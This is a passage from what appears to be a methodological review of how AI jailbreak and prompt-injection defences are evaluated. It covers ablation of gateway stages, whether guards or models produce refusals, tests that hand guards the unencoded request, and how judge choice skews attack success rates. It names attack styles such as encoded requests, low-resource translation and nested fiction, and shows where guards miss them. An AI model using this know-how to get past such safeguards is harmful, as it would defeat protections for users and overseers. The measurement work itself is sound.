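Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have a similar problem. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no empty value for a component's output, so removing a component always means putting something in its place. The usual choices are zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. When the researchers replaced the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction, the three choices gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When they kept only those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with outputs from other inputs.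 *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

The design of some defences gives "off" only one sensible meaning. In *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), several gates each return a verdict, and any one of them can block an input. A gate that is switched off can no longer block, but the others work as before, so every input still gets a decision.

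### How many decisions the verdicts control

The original arbitrator's verdicts released 12 inputs, all attacks. Fixing every verdict at "malicious" blocked those 12 and changed nothing else, so a constant verdict did slightly better than the neural classifier. Fixing every verdict at "benign" released another 140 inputs, also all attacks. The arbitrator's verdicts can therefore affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions (0.6%), all on attacks.

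These counts depend on how the researchers score "allow_limited", the status the gateway gives an input freed by the release rule. They counted it as an allow because the gateway executes such requests and, despite the name, they found no restriction anywhere in the code. If a company blocked these requests, letting the band through would change no decisions, and fixing every verdict at "benign" would change 12. The large gap between deletion and substitution would disappear, and the arbitrator would matter even less.

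The same choice can greatly change a headline result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) audits CASCADE, an earlier gateway by the same researchers. For a single run of one configuration, it reports a false-positive rate of 11.70% if sending a harmless input to human review counts as a false alarm, and 1.51% if only an outright block does.

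### Observation 1

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş explain the arbitrator's small effect with a general statement that they call Observation 1. Let *B* be the band. The *admissible set* A is the part of *B* that a benign verdict may release, meaning the inputs that the gateway allows after "benign" and blocks after "malicious". With everything else in the gateway fixed, exchanging one classifier *v* for another classifier *w* can change decisions only inside that set:

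{x : decision with v ≠ decision with w} ⊆ A ⊆ B

The second half compares a classifier with one that always answers "malicious", which blocks the entire band. A classifier can improve on that only by releasing harmless inputs, and it loses ground whenever it releases an attack:

gain = harmless inputs released − attacks released ≤ harmless inputs in A

If *p* is the share of attacks in the band, A can contain at most (1 − *p*)|B| harmless inputs. In BARBICAN, 96.82% of the band were attacks, which leaves 237 harmless inputs. Even a perfect arbitrator could therefore have made at most 237 more correct decisions out of 25,000 than one that always answered "malicious". The substitution runs lower this limit to zero, because they show that A holds 152 attacks and no harmless inputs.

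The statement follows almost directly from the definition of A, so no experiment is needed to confirm it, but A itself must be measured. The limit applies only to gains, so a bad arbitrator could still have lost up to 152 detections.

A classifier's accuracy can be only loosely related to its effect on what the gateway blocks. In a hypothetical band of ten inputs, eight are attacks and two are harmless. A benign verdict from the classifier can release only three of them, two attacks and one harmless input. The gateway blocks the other seven whatever the verdict.

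| Classifier in the stage | Correct verdicts | Correct decisions by the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | 8 | 8 |
| Always "benign" | 2 | 7 |
| Right on all ten | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong only on one attack in A | 9 | 8 |
| Right only on the three inputs in A | 3 | 9 |

A contains only one harmless input, so no classifier can beat "always malicious" by more than one decision. The perfect classifier achieves that, but so does one that is wrong about seven inputs out of ten, because the gateway blocks all seven anyway. The classifier with nine correct verdicts does no better than "always malicious".

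If the stage in this example always answers "malicious" and a researcher removes it by letting everything in the band through, all ten decisions change, including seven that would have been the same whatever the stage answered.

### Repairing and replacing the arbitrator

BARBICAN's arbitrator had been running with a faulty tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads. A setting meant for a different family of models inserted "unknown" markers between words, which increased one text from 29 tokens to 51. Over the whole test set, the arbitrator's AUC was 0.392, worse than guessing. The fault was not visible in any of the gateway's published figures, because the arbitrator can change so few decisions that it can fail completely without affecting those figures.

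Correcting the tokenizer raised the AUC to 0.855. In a separate test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model replaced the arbitrator and separated attacks from harmless inputs even better.

| Arbitrator | AUC within the band | "Benign" verdicts | Inputs released | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, faulty | 0.37 | 1,342 | 12 | 80.67% |
| Repaired | 0.79 | 2,747 | 53 | 80.34% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.92 | 1,798 | 4 | 80.74% |
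| Always "malicious" | n/a | 0 | 0 | 80.77% |

Every input released was an attack, and the FPR was 4.16% in all four cases. The number of attacks blocked is 10,096 (the total with the constant) minus the number released. Repairing the classifier made the gateway slightly worse because the better classifier was more likely to answer "benign", and that answer could release only attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly recognised 202 harmless inputs in the band, but BARBICAN blocked them all.

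Running the gateway on a second computer with a different type of processor was an accidental version of the same test. On that computer, 166 of the arbitrator's verdicts reversed, but only two of the gateway's decisions changed.

The arbitrator was also slow. Fixing its verdict at "malicious" without running the classifier cut the average processing time from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds per request. For this test set, a developer would benefit from replacing the arbitrator with that fixed verdict, but would lose hundreds of detections by using BARBICAN's own off switch.

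Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turn the method into an automatic check that developers can run after every change to the code. They borrow from mutation testing, in which programmers plant deliberate errors to see whether their tests detect them. Here the planted error is a stage that always returns the same verdict. If the gateway's decisions stay the same under both constant verdicts, the stage's verdicts don't affect the output.

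### When the result recurs

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also built a simulated cascade from public classifiers to test whether the result was specific to BARBICAN. It recurred whenever the routing concentrated attacks in the band. The formula predicts this, because a larger *p* leaves fewer harmless inputs for a good classifier to let through. Efficient routing tends to concentrate attacks this way, so the last stage can add less as the early stages get better at picking out suspicious inputs.

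CASCADE is a second real example, though from the same group. It sent 1,628 of 5,000 inputs to a Llama 3 model, and 92.94% of those were attacks. If only blocks count as detections, replacing the model with a constant answer of "malicious" would have changed 136 decisions, 70 for the better and 66 for the worse, so the constant was about as accurate as the model. If being sent to review also counts as a detection, the model changed nothing, because a condition in the code kept all 90 inputs it classified as harmless in review. Acting on those verdicts would have removed 57 false alarms but missed 33 more attacks.

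But CASCADE's model also reduced human review, which neither count includes. It blocked 1,492 inputs that would otherwise have waited for a person, cutting the share of traffic sent to human review from 68.5% to 38.6%. A constant "block" verdict would have shortened the queue slightly more and avoided the delay of about 2.5 seconds for each request sent to the model, but it would also have blocked every harmless input in the group.

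Deletion and substitution agree for one stage of BARBICAN, the undocumented step that blocks some inputs already marked as allowed. Switching it off loses 1,146 detections and removes 75 false alarms, a larger effect than deleting the arbitrator, however deletion is defined. The step receives 15,605 inputs, of which 22.75% are attacks, and blocks 1,221, of which 93.86% are attacks. No constant output can replace this step, because it has to pick out a minority of its inputs. Blocking all 15,605 would have stopped every harmless prompt in the test, and blocking 1,221 at random would have caught only about 278 attacks.

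Deletion also works in defences that run every component on every input, because removing one component then loses exactly the inputs that it alone flags. But it still doesn't show what the component recognises. The researchers tested LLM Guard, an open-source set of scanners, on separately collected prompts. Its code scanner flagged every document containing a coding question, whether or not anyone had planted an attack in it. Removing that scanner reduced the share of attacks caught from 57.9% to 42.1% and the false positive rate from 24.1% to 11.2%.

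### When one decision affects the next

Observation 1 treats each input separately, which requires that the verdict on one input does not affect later ones. BARBICAN has a rule that breaks this condition by lowering both thresholds by 0.10 once the gateway has refused more than 62.5% of a user's requests. All test prompts came from the same user, and the gateway had refused about 42% of them by the end of the normal run, so the rule stayed inactive.

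The mechanism that lowers the thresholds became active when the researchers changed the blocking step to block every input it received. The user had passed the 62.5% limit before the first measured prompt, so the thresholds stayed low for all 25,000 prompts, and the number of inputs in the arbitrator's band doubled to 14,944. The FPR with this change was 100% when calculated from the stored records of the normal run, but 96.90% in the live system, because the lower thresholds sent more inputs to the arbitrator and fewer through the altered step. The calculation from stored records measures the effect of the step alone, which is usually the purpose of an ablation. The live result also includes the effects of the step's output on the rest of the system, as a company would experience them.

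CASCADE's thresholds change after a warm-up period. In a 5,000-request run, its score rule blocked 24 requests, all within the first 48. Twelve of the blocked texts appeared again later, and each time the gateway sent them to review instead of blocking them. Reordering the prompts could therefore change the results even if every component stayed the same. Shuffling all 25,000 of BARBICAN's prompts, however, changed none of its decisions.

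### Prompts from the developers' own generator

The developers chose which tests to run on their own system. They released the records of each run, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Nobody else can repeat the experiments yet, because the developers are withholding the source code and the prompt texts until a student has defended a thesis.

The prompts are a more serious limitation. The project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000, and classifying prompts by their first word alone gives the correct label for 96.7% of the full set. This particularly affects the deletion results. Removing the five rescue rules loses 937 detections, more than removing any documented tier, but four of the five match only formatting that the generator produces, such as the heading "Turn 2 - User:", and never fired on the prompts from public collections. The ablation correctly measures how much the rules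 contribute on this test set, but provides almost no evidence of how much they would contribute elsewhere.

Some labels are also wrong. Of the set's 1,000 "malicious" prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, 468 are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The set also labels 495 plainly worded harmful requests "benign". The claim that the arbitrator's verdicts affect only attacks relies on these labels.

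The researchers therefore collected 3,003 new records from the original public sources. Excluding record types with doubtful labels, 323 of these entered the band, and only 43.65% of those were attacks. A good arbitrator could now have improved the results by releasing the roughly 180 harmless inputs. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 of them benign, but the gateway still blocked all 114, so including the arbitrator changed no decisions. On these records, the arbitrator had no effect because of the rules for releasing an input, not because of a concentration of attacks. A developer who wanted the arbitrator to matter would have to loosen those rules, since routing more harmless traffic to it under the current ones would only get more of that traffic blocked.

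### The same classifier in another position

Constant substitution measures the value of a stage's verdicts only in its current position. Prompt Guard 2 changed 16 decisions as the arbitrator and 1,015 as the semantic stage, an earlier stage whose scores help decide which inputs go to review. As the semantic stage, it brought improvements that a developer would have had no reason to expect from the arbitrator's results. It raised the share of attacks blocked on the main test set from 80.67% to 81.31% and lowered the false positive rate from 4.16% to 3.69%. On the new records, it raised the share blocked from 31.2% to 45.4%.

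The admissible set also depends on the other stages. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the semantic position, using it as the arbitrator too changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The conditions for accepting a benign verdict had blocked nearly everything before, but the new semantic scores satisfied them, and the gate let 735 inputs through. An arbitrator that had almost no effect became harmful after a different stage changed, so a developer has to measure A again whenever anything upstream changes.

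Even with the classifier in the better position, the gateway caught far fewer attacks than the classifier did alone. On the new records, Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% of attacks with an FPR of 16.9%. With Prompt Guard 2 as its semantic stage, BARBICAN caught 45.4% with an FPR of 17.1%.

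## Whether the guard or the model produced the refusal

BARBICAN would have blocked most of the inputs in its review band whatever its arbitrator answered. A guard in front of a safety-trained model creates a similar overlap, because the model would refuse many of the blocked requests on its own. The ASR of the whole system doesn't show which of the two stopped an attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guard's refusals and the model's separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. One guard's share of the refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the text it received.

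### Counting blocks and refusals separately

The guards in this count check each input before the model runs. If a guard classifies the input as unsafe, it returns a fixed refusal message and the system never queries the model. Otherwise, it passes the input to the model unchanged. Each refusal therefore comes from the guard or the model, but not both. The researchers count the guard's blocks by searching the stored responses for its exact message, and a judge (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini) identifies refusals among the remaining responses.

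guard's share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

Researchers can count the guard's blocks in any experiment whose responses they kept, without running the model again. They have to search for the guard's exact refusal message, because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

The method is less informative for guards that check outputs. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a commercial service that returns a preset message when it blocks an input, but can also check the model's response and replace it with a preset message. The original response may itself have been a refusal, and an evaluator would have to save it to find out.

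Exact matching also fails if two components leave the same record. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested a gate that checks AI agents' requests against two layers of permissions: the host system's permissions and a further set of rules called a ticket. The gate recorded the same reason whichever layer refused a request, so the researchers recomputed the source of all 1,473 refusals from the stored permissions. They attributed 798 to the host system's permissions and 675 to the ticket. Where several ticket rules would have refused the same request, a procedure fixed in advance determined which rule to credit.

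### One guard, three different shares

Zhang and colleagues' main example is WildGuard, an open guard that reads only text. They placed it in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two small open models that accept text and images. Each run used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Some runs disguised the requests with one of two encodings, called "code" and "logic" here after their notation.

| What WildGuard received | Model and encoding | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
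|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the request | InternVL3, none | 0 | 91 | 0% |
| No part of the request | Pixtral, none | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| The encoded request, as sent | InternVL3, code | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| The encoded request, as sent | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| The encoded request, as sent | Pixtral, code | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| The encoded request, as sent | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% |
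| The plain request behind the encoding | All four combinations | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the 0% runs, the requests were in images, which a text-only guard never receives. Zhang and colleagues describe the defence, models, requests and judge as the same throughout, but the 0% runs used plainly worded requests and the others used encoded ones. The matched comparison for the 0% is therefore the same plain requests sent as text, and WildGuard blocked all 100 of those.

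To check whether a guard that blocked nothing was misclassifying requests, the researchers ran two benign arms on InternVL3, one with ordinary harmless requests and one with harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. When the requests were in images, WildGuard blocked none of the 100 in either benign arm and none of the 100 harmful ones, because the test code removed the image before calling the guard and left it nothing to classify. When the requests were in text, WildGuard blocked 100 harmful requests, 78 suspicious-looking ones and 13 ordinary ones.

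GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reads images as well as text, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in images, and InternVL3, the model behind it, refused the other one. With WildGuard as the guard instead, the judge counted 91 refusals, all from InternVL3 itself. The judge's totals of 100 and 91 make the two systems look similar, even though almost all the refusals in the first came from the guard and all those in the second came from the model.

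Only the runs with encoded requests show how WildGuard would handle an encoded attack in use. Zhang and colleagues conclude from them that the guard produces a minority of the refusals, but that depends on what counts as a refusal. With the code encoding, a second judge also labelled 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals and 14 of Pixtral's 35 as harmful, because a model can refuse and then partly help. If those responses don't count as refusals, WildGuard's share rises to 57% on both models (28 of 49). With the logic encoding, it stays below half, at 43% and 45%.

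The samples are also small. The guard accounted for 28 of 62 refusals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 57% for its share. The evidence supports the view that the guard and the model each produced a substantial share of the refusals, but doesn't establish which produced more.

### How a test can give the guard the plain request

The 99% share comes from an error that an evaluator can easily make when testing a guard against encoded attacks:

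1. The test code takes a plain harmful request from a benchmark and encodes it.
2. It gives the guard the plain request instead of the encoded one.
3. The guard recognises the plain request and blocks it, so the model never runs.
4. The judge records a failed attack.

No guard in use could receive that plain text, because an attacker sends only the encoded version. If the guard lets a request through, the model receives the encoded version, so the guard and the model can get different inputs in the same trial. Zhang and colleagues trace the error to a reference implementation with only one field for the prompt. They call its effect *grant inflation*, because the test grants the defence a text that it would not otherwise have:

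inflation = ASR with the encoded text − ASR with the plain text

A matched baseline does not reveal the error. On InternVL3 with the code encoding, the ASR was 57% without a defence, 48% when WildGuard received the encoded text and 1% when it received the plain request. The apparent reduction of 56 points splits into two parts:

57 − 1 = (57 − 48) + (48 − 1) = 9 + 47

Of the 56 points, nine come from the guard as a customer would use it and the rest from the plain request, which the test adds along with the guard. The defended and undefended runs used the same model, attacks and judge, so checking those would not have exposed the problem.

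Across the four combinations of model and encoding, WildGuard lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points with the encoded text and by 38 to 59 points with the plain request.

### Inflation in three kinds of defence

Zhang and colleagues tested two other defences for the same error. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced ECSO, which has the model check its first answer. If the model flags that answer as harmful, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and gets a new answer. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times, collects an answer to each version and selects one by majority vote.

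ECSO does nothing unless the input includes an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated image in the ECSO runs and measured a separate baseline with that image.

| ASR | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57% | 39% | 60% | 51% |
| WildGuard, encoded text | 48% | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| WildGuard, plain request | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
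| SemanticSmooth, encoded text | 2% | 30% | 2% | 47% |
| SemanticSmooth, plain request | 3% | 33% | 3% | 49% |
| No defence, unrelated image | 50% | 50% | 53% | 43% |
| ECSO, encoded text | 48% | 43% | 52% | 47% |
| ECSO, plain request | 12% | 26% | 29% | 35% |

The inflation is 24 to 47 points for WildGuard and 12 to 36 for ECSO, although ECSO's 12-point result is not statistically significant. SemanticSmooth shows no inflation; its ASR was 1 to 3 points higher with the plain request, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers collected all the data again, the three defences ranked in the same order, but one of ECSO's values fell from 23 points to 10.

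Whether ECSO appears to work at all depends on the error. With the plain request, ECSO lowered the ASR by 8 to 38 points. With the encoded text, the changes were −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none of them significant.

The largest difference was on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model from Google. With the code encoding, the ASR was 63 points lower with an unrelated image, which activates ECSO, than without one when ECSO received the plain request, but only 3 points lower when it received the encoded text. The researchers had collected those results on different days, so they repeated four of the commercial-model comparisons with both versions in one collection. Using the plain request still inflated the reduction by 23 to 49 points. There was no such inflation on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the logic encoding, where the reductions were 24 points with the plain request and 27 with the encoded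 text.

In SemanticSmooth, the model answers rewordings of the encoded prompt, and only the internal judge that helps choose among those answers sees the plain request. Showing the judge the plain request changed at least 96% of final responses in the researchers' check, but rarely changed whether the chosen response was harmful. SemanticSmooth nearly eliminated successful attacks that used the code encoding but had much less effect on those that used the logic encoding.

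In the companion study *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same error in their own earlier tests of ECSO and SemanticSmooth. Correcting it changed the results by only −4 to +7 points. The correction may have mattered less there because the study counts a request as broken if any of eleven attacks succeeds, so stopping one attack makes no difference when another still works.

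### Testing ECSO one stage at a time

WildGuard, ECSO and SemanticSmooth differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show why the inflation varies. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the text inside ECSO, which can query the model four times:

1. The model answers the prompt as sent.
2. The model checks whether that answer is harmful.
3. If so, the model describes the image.
4. The model answers again from the description, without the image.

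The plain request can enter at steps 2, 3 and 4. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the harm check in step 2 would account for most of the inflation, because that check makes the defence's decision. They then gave the plain request to one step at a time.

| Steps that received the plain request | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
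| None | 48% | 43% | 52% | 47% |
| Harm check only | 45% | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Image description only | 43% | 48% | 45% | 47% |
| New answer only | 30% | 49% | 26% | 44% |
| All three | 12% | 26% | 29% | 35% |

The results refuted the prediction. Giving the plain request to the harm check changed the ASR by only 3 or 4 points, sometimes upwards, and no change was significant. Having the model write its new answer to the plain request instead of the encoded attack had a significant effect only with the code encoding, where the ASR fell by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral. A safety-trained model is more likely to refuse a request it can read plainly, so the error made the attack easier to refuse without making ECSO better at detecting it.

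Like any one-at-a-time design, this experiment can miss interactions. On InternVL3 with the logic encoding, each step alone raised the ASR by 3 to 6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17 points. ECSO's design may explain this. It uses the new answer only when the harm check flags the first one, so a better harm check may help only if the new answer is also safer. Giving the plain request to both steps at once would test this explanation, but the researchers didn't run that combination. Their results show that the harm check contributes little on its own, but don't rule out a contribution in combination with the new answer.

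### Refusals emitted and harm prevented

The harm a guard prevents depends on what the model would have done with the blocked requests, so the guard's share of refusals doesn't measure it. Suppose a guard blocks the same eight of ten harmful prompts in front of two models. Without the guard, model A refuses eight of the ten and model B refuses two. The guard therefore prevents at most two answers from model A but at least six from model B.

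| Invented example, ten prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the guard | 2 | 8 |
| Blocked prompts that the model would have refused | 7 | 1 |
| Blocked prompts that the model would have answered | 1 | 7 |
| Model refusals with the guard | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answers with the guard | 1 | 1 |
| Guard's share of refusals | 89% | 89% |

With the guard installed, systems A and B each have eight blocked prompts, one model refusal and an ASR of 10%. The guard prevented one harmful answer from A and seven from B, but measuring this requires running both systems without the guard on the same ten prompts, because a different set might be easier or harder for the model to refuse.

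Llama Guard 3, Meta's text-only guard, blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded requests in front of both InternVL3 and Pixtral. It accounted for 84% of the refusals with InternVL3 and 89% with Pixtral. The guard reduced the attack success rate on Pixtral from 45% to 9%, but the rate on InternVL3 was 5% with or without it. If the guard's blocks had been unrelated to InternVL3's failures, the guard should have stopped about four of the five attacks that succeeded. The guard and the model may fail on the same requests, although five attacks are too few to say much about why.

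In the encoded runs, a guard's share could be highest where it prevented the least harm. WildGuard's 45% share on InternVL3 with the code encoding was its largest of the four, but its 28 blocks there reduced harmful answers by only 9, so most of them fell on requests that InternVL3 wouldn't have answered harmfully. The same number of blocks on Pixtral reduced harmful answers by 16.

*WildGuard* (2024) reported a larger contrast in a test where the guard screened both prompts and responses. The guard lowered the attack success rate by 77.4 points (from 79.8% to 2.4%) on Tulu 2, an open model, but by only 1.6 points (from 2.3% to 0.7%) on the same test when Tulu 2 had additional safety training.

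Measuring refusals of harmless requests also requires running the model without the guard. In *Blind, Not Weak*, InternVL3 refused 59.8% of a set of difficult harmless requests without any guard and 59.3% with Llama Guard 3. Reporting only the second figure would make the guard seem to block many harmless requests, although the model itself produced nearly all of the refusals.

### How far the evidence extends

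Zhang and colleagues calculated the guard's share from data they had already collected. They then registered two predictions and confirmed both on 20 new runs. The share applies only to guards that block inputs with a fixed message, so it can't describe ECSO or SemanticSmooth. An outside auditor who doesn't know the message would have to infer which refusals came from the guard.

The comparison of the three defences covers two small models and two encodings, so the exact percentages may not hold for other guards, models or attacks. Testing a second model adds little independent evidence about WildGuard's block counts, because WildGuard's verdict depends only on its input and both models received the same encoded requests.

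With 100 prompts per run, the smaller effects are also uncertain. The ASR varied by up to 10 points between repeated collections under the same settings, enough to account for WildGuard's 9-point benefit on InternVL3 with the code encoding. After a correction for 24 related tests, only three reductions measured with the encoded text remained significant. Two must be SemanticSmooth's very large reductions with the code encoding, so at most one belongs to WildGuard. In the second collection, WildGuard lowered the ASR by 14 to 28 points in all four combinations, which makes a real benefit more likely.

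The guard's blocks can be counted exactly, but counting the model's refusals requires a judge, which can misclassify a response because of its wording. Zhang and colleagues rescored ECSO's results on commercial models with four judges. With the code encoding, all four showed the same direction of effect, but their attack success rates for the same responses differed by a factor of two to four.

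## How the wording of a refusal changes the score

According to *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), the four judges that rescored ECSO's responses produced different attack success rates (ASRs) because they scored differently the responses that rebuilt the runnable structure of an attack without its harmful content. A defence can change how often a model gives borderline responses like these, or how it words its refusals. Either change can alter the measured ASR without changing how much harmful help the model gives.

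### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and adds two rules. A provider's block message counts as a refusal, and a response shorter than ten characters can't count as a success. This judge costs nothing to run and always gives the same verdict for the same response, so it was practical to use on about 215,000 responses.

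Phrase lists identify refusals by wording alone. The list in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) includes "As an AI", so a response that opens with those words and then gives complete instructions counts as a refusal. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", which also occurs in helpful answers. Both papers use the list alongside other checks. The score also depends on where the judge looks for the phrase. Early jailbreak studies often checked only the start of a response, which misses a refusal that follows a paragraph of explanation. Searching the whole response finds that refusal, but it also counts a harmful answer with one cautious sentence as a refusal.

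Searching responses for a list of refusal phrases works reasonably well when models refuse in stock phrases. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) found that this kind of string matching detected most refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, and showed overall trends similar to WildGuard's. On harmful requests, string matching differed slightly from human labels.

The next kind of judge is a classifier fine-tuned on labelled responses. The HarmBench classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, takes a harmful request and a response and predicts whether the response carries out the request. Researchers also use guard models such as WildGuard as judges, although text can be harmful without answering the request. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a guard model used this way inflated success rates on encoded and code-based attacks by 41–68%, because it flagged responses that only repeated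 the request.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. Some instructions ask for a single overall verdict. StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, instead asks whether the model refused and how convincing and how specific the response was, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) ÷ 8

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores 0. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts a score above 0.5 as a success. A response with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and counts as a success, but one with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not. Under the rubric, the judge should disregard disclaimers in most cases and treat a response with no specific help as a refusal, whatever its wording.

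A language model used as a judge may not follow its instructions. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from the definition they already used. A judge can also refuse to give a verdict. *Think Before Refusal* avoids this problem by using string matching and then human review.

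### Responses that fit neither label

A judge with only two labels must assign one of them to every response, including responses that are neither a plain refusal nor a useful answer.

| Response to a harmful request | Harmful help given | Verdict of a phrase list | Verdict of a correctly applied rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then full instructions | Yes | Refusal | Success |
| Request repeated or translated | No | Success | Refusal |
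| Long safety discussion with no listed phrase | No | Success | Refusal |
| Some of the steps, with warnings | Some | Depends on the wording of the warnings | Depends on the ratings |
| Broken text or symbols | No | Success | Refusal |

*REFLECTOR* (2026), a paper on a defence, gives "I think it's illegal to do so" and "####" as examples of safe responses that phrase lists count as successful attacks. The ten-character minimum described above would catch "####", but not a much longer string of the same symbol.

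Partial refusals can change which of two defences looks better, or by how much. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tests both its own method and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless prompts that models often refuse. Fine-tuning produced partial refusals on 1.0% of the prompts and UpSafe°C on 9.7%, so the comparison depends on how an evaluator counts them.

| Treatment of partial refusals | Refusal rate, fine-tuning | Refusal rate, UpSafe°C | Gap in points |
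|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 39.9% | 30.1% | 9.8 |
| Counted as half | 40.4% | 35.0% | 5.4 |
| Counted in full | 40.9% | 39.8% | 1.1 |

The median partial refusal had 2,227 characters, much closer to the 2,787 of a full answer than to the 48 of a full refusal. But a long response can still be useless, so length is not enough to decide which rule is fair.

Adding a third label creates a different problem. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels some responses "ambiguous", such as a reply that only asks the user for missing text. These count towards the total number of responses but not as harmful compliance or as refusals. This rule is sensible for a vague prompt, but a defence that answered every request with a question would score 0% on both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests, even though it helped nobody.

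### How the judge's errors enter the ASR

Nguyen and colleagues express the effect of these errors in a formula. Let *h* be the share of responses that are truly harmful. The judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of harmful responses that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate *f* is the share of harmless responses that it counts as successes. Then

measured ASR = s × h + f × (1 − h)

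These two rates describe the judge in the same way they describe a detector. A defence that changes *s* or *f* changes the measured ASR even when *h* stays the same. In the invented examples below, the first defence only changes the wording of harmful answers, while the second prevents most of the harm but makes the remaining responses harder to judge.

| Invented example | h | s | f | Measured ASR |
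|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the first defence | 40% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| With the first defence | 40% | 45% | 0% | 18% |
| Without the second defence | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |
| With the second defence | 10% | 90% | 30% | 36% |

The first defence seems to halve the ASR and does nothing. The second removes three quarters of the harm and seems almost useless.

Using one judge for both arms is the obvious precaution, and it works if *s* and *f* are the same in both. In that case the formula gives

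measured fall in ASR = (s − f) × true fall in h

An imperfect judge then understates the effect but keeps its direction, provided that *s* is larger than *f*. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the second defence's true fall of 30 points would measure as 25.5, leaving an ASR of 13.5%. The actual result splits into that fall and the extra false positives:

39 − 36 = (39 − 13.5) + (13.5 − 36) = 25.5 − 22.5

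The two arms can therefore share the same judge, instructions and cut-off and still not be matched. A defence is meant to change the responses, and the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate depend partly on those responses.

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of small differences in *f*. If an attack counts as successful when any of *K* responses passes the judge, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1% gives a false success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. At an error rate of 0.1%, the figure would be 4.9%. A defence that raised *f* from 0.1% to 1% could therefore appear to add almost 35 points to the ASR, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

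### One attack, three success rates

Nguyen and colleagues compared judges on eight jailbreaks against three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Each attack used the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translates a request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with relatively little training text, and translates the model's responses back into English.

| Judge | Translation attack, successes out of 150 | ASR | Rank among eight attacks |
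|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 144 | 96.0% | 1st |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% | 1st |
| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric | 4 | 2.7% | 8th |

The researchers read Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had apparently treated translation as the task. A phrase list counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal. The trained classifier made the same mistake on at least 21 of the translations, since it counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes.

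The rubric judge was not always the strictest of the three. On DeepInception, an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction, it counted 56 successes out of 150, while the classifier counted none. The classifier's developers had trained it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which may have prepared it poorly for judging stories.

Nguyen and colleagues did not check the rubric judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate. The judges also differed in how they handled the four translated versions of each request. Under the phrase list, a request counted as a success if at least one response contained no refusal phrase, while the classifier judged a single response picked by a separate model. Even with these problems, 96% is not believable, because most of the responses that the researchers read from one model were translations.

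In another test, the researchers asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% by phrase list, 80% by classifier and 50% by rubric. One researcher read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. Some responses counted toward the higher figures were incoherent text containing words from the request.

### A refusal in front of a harmful answer

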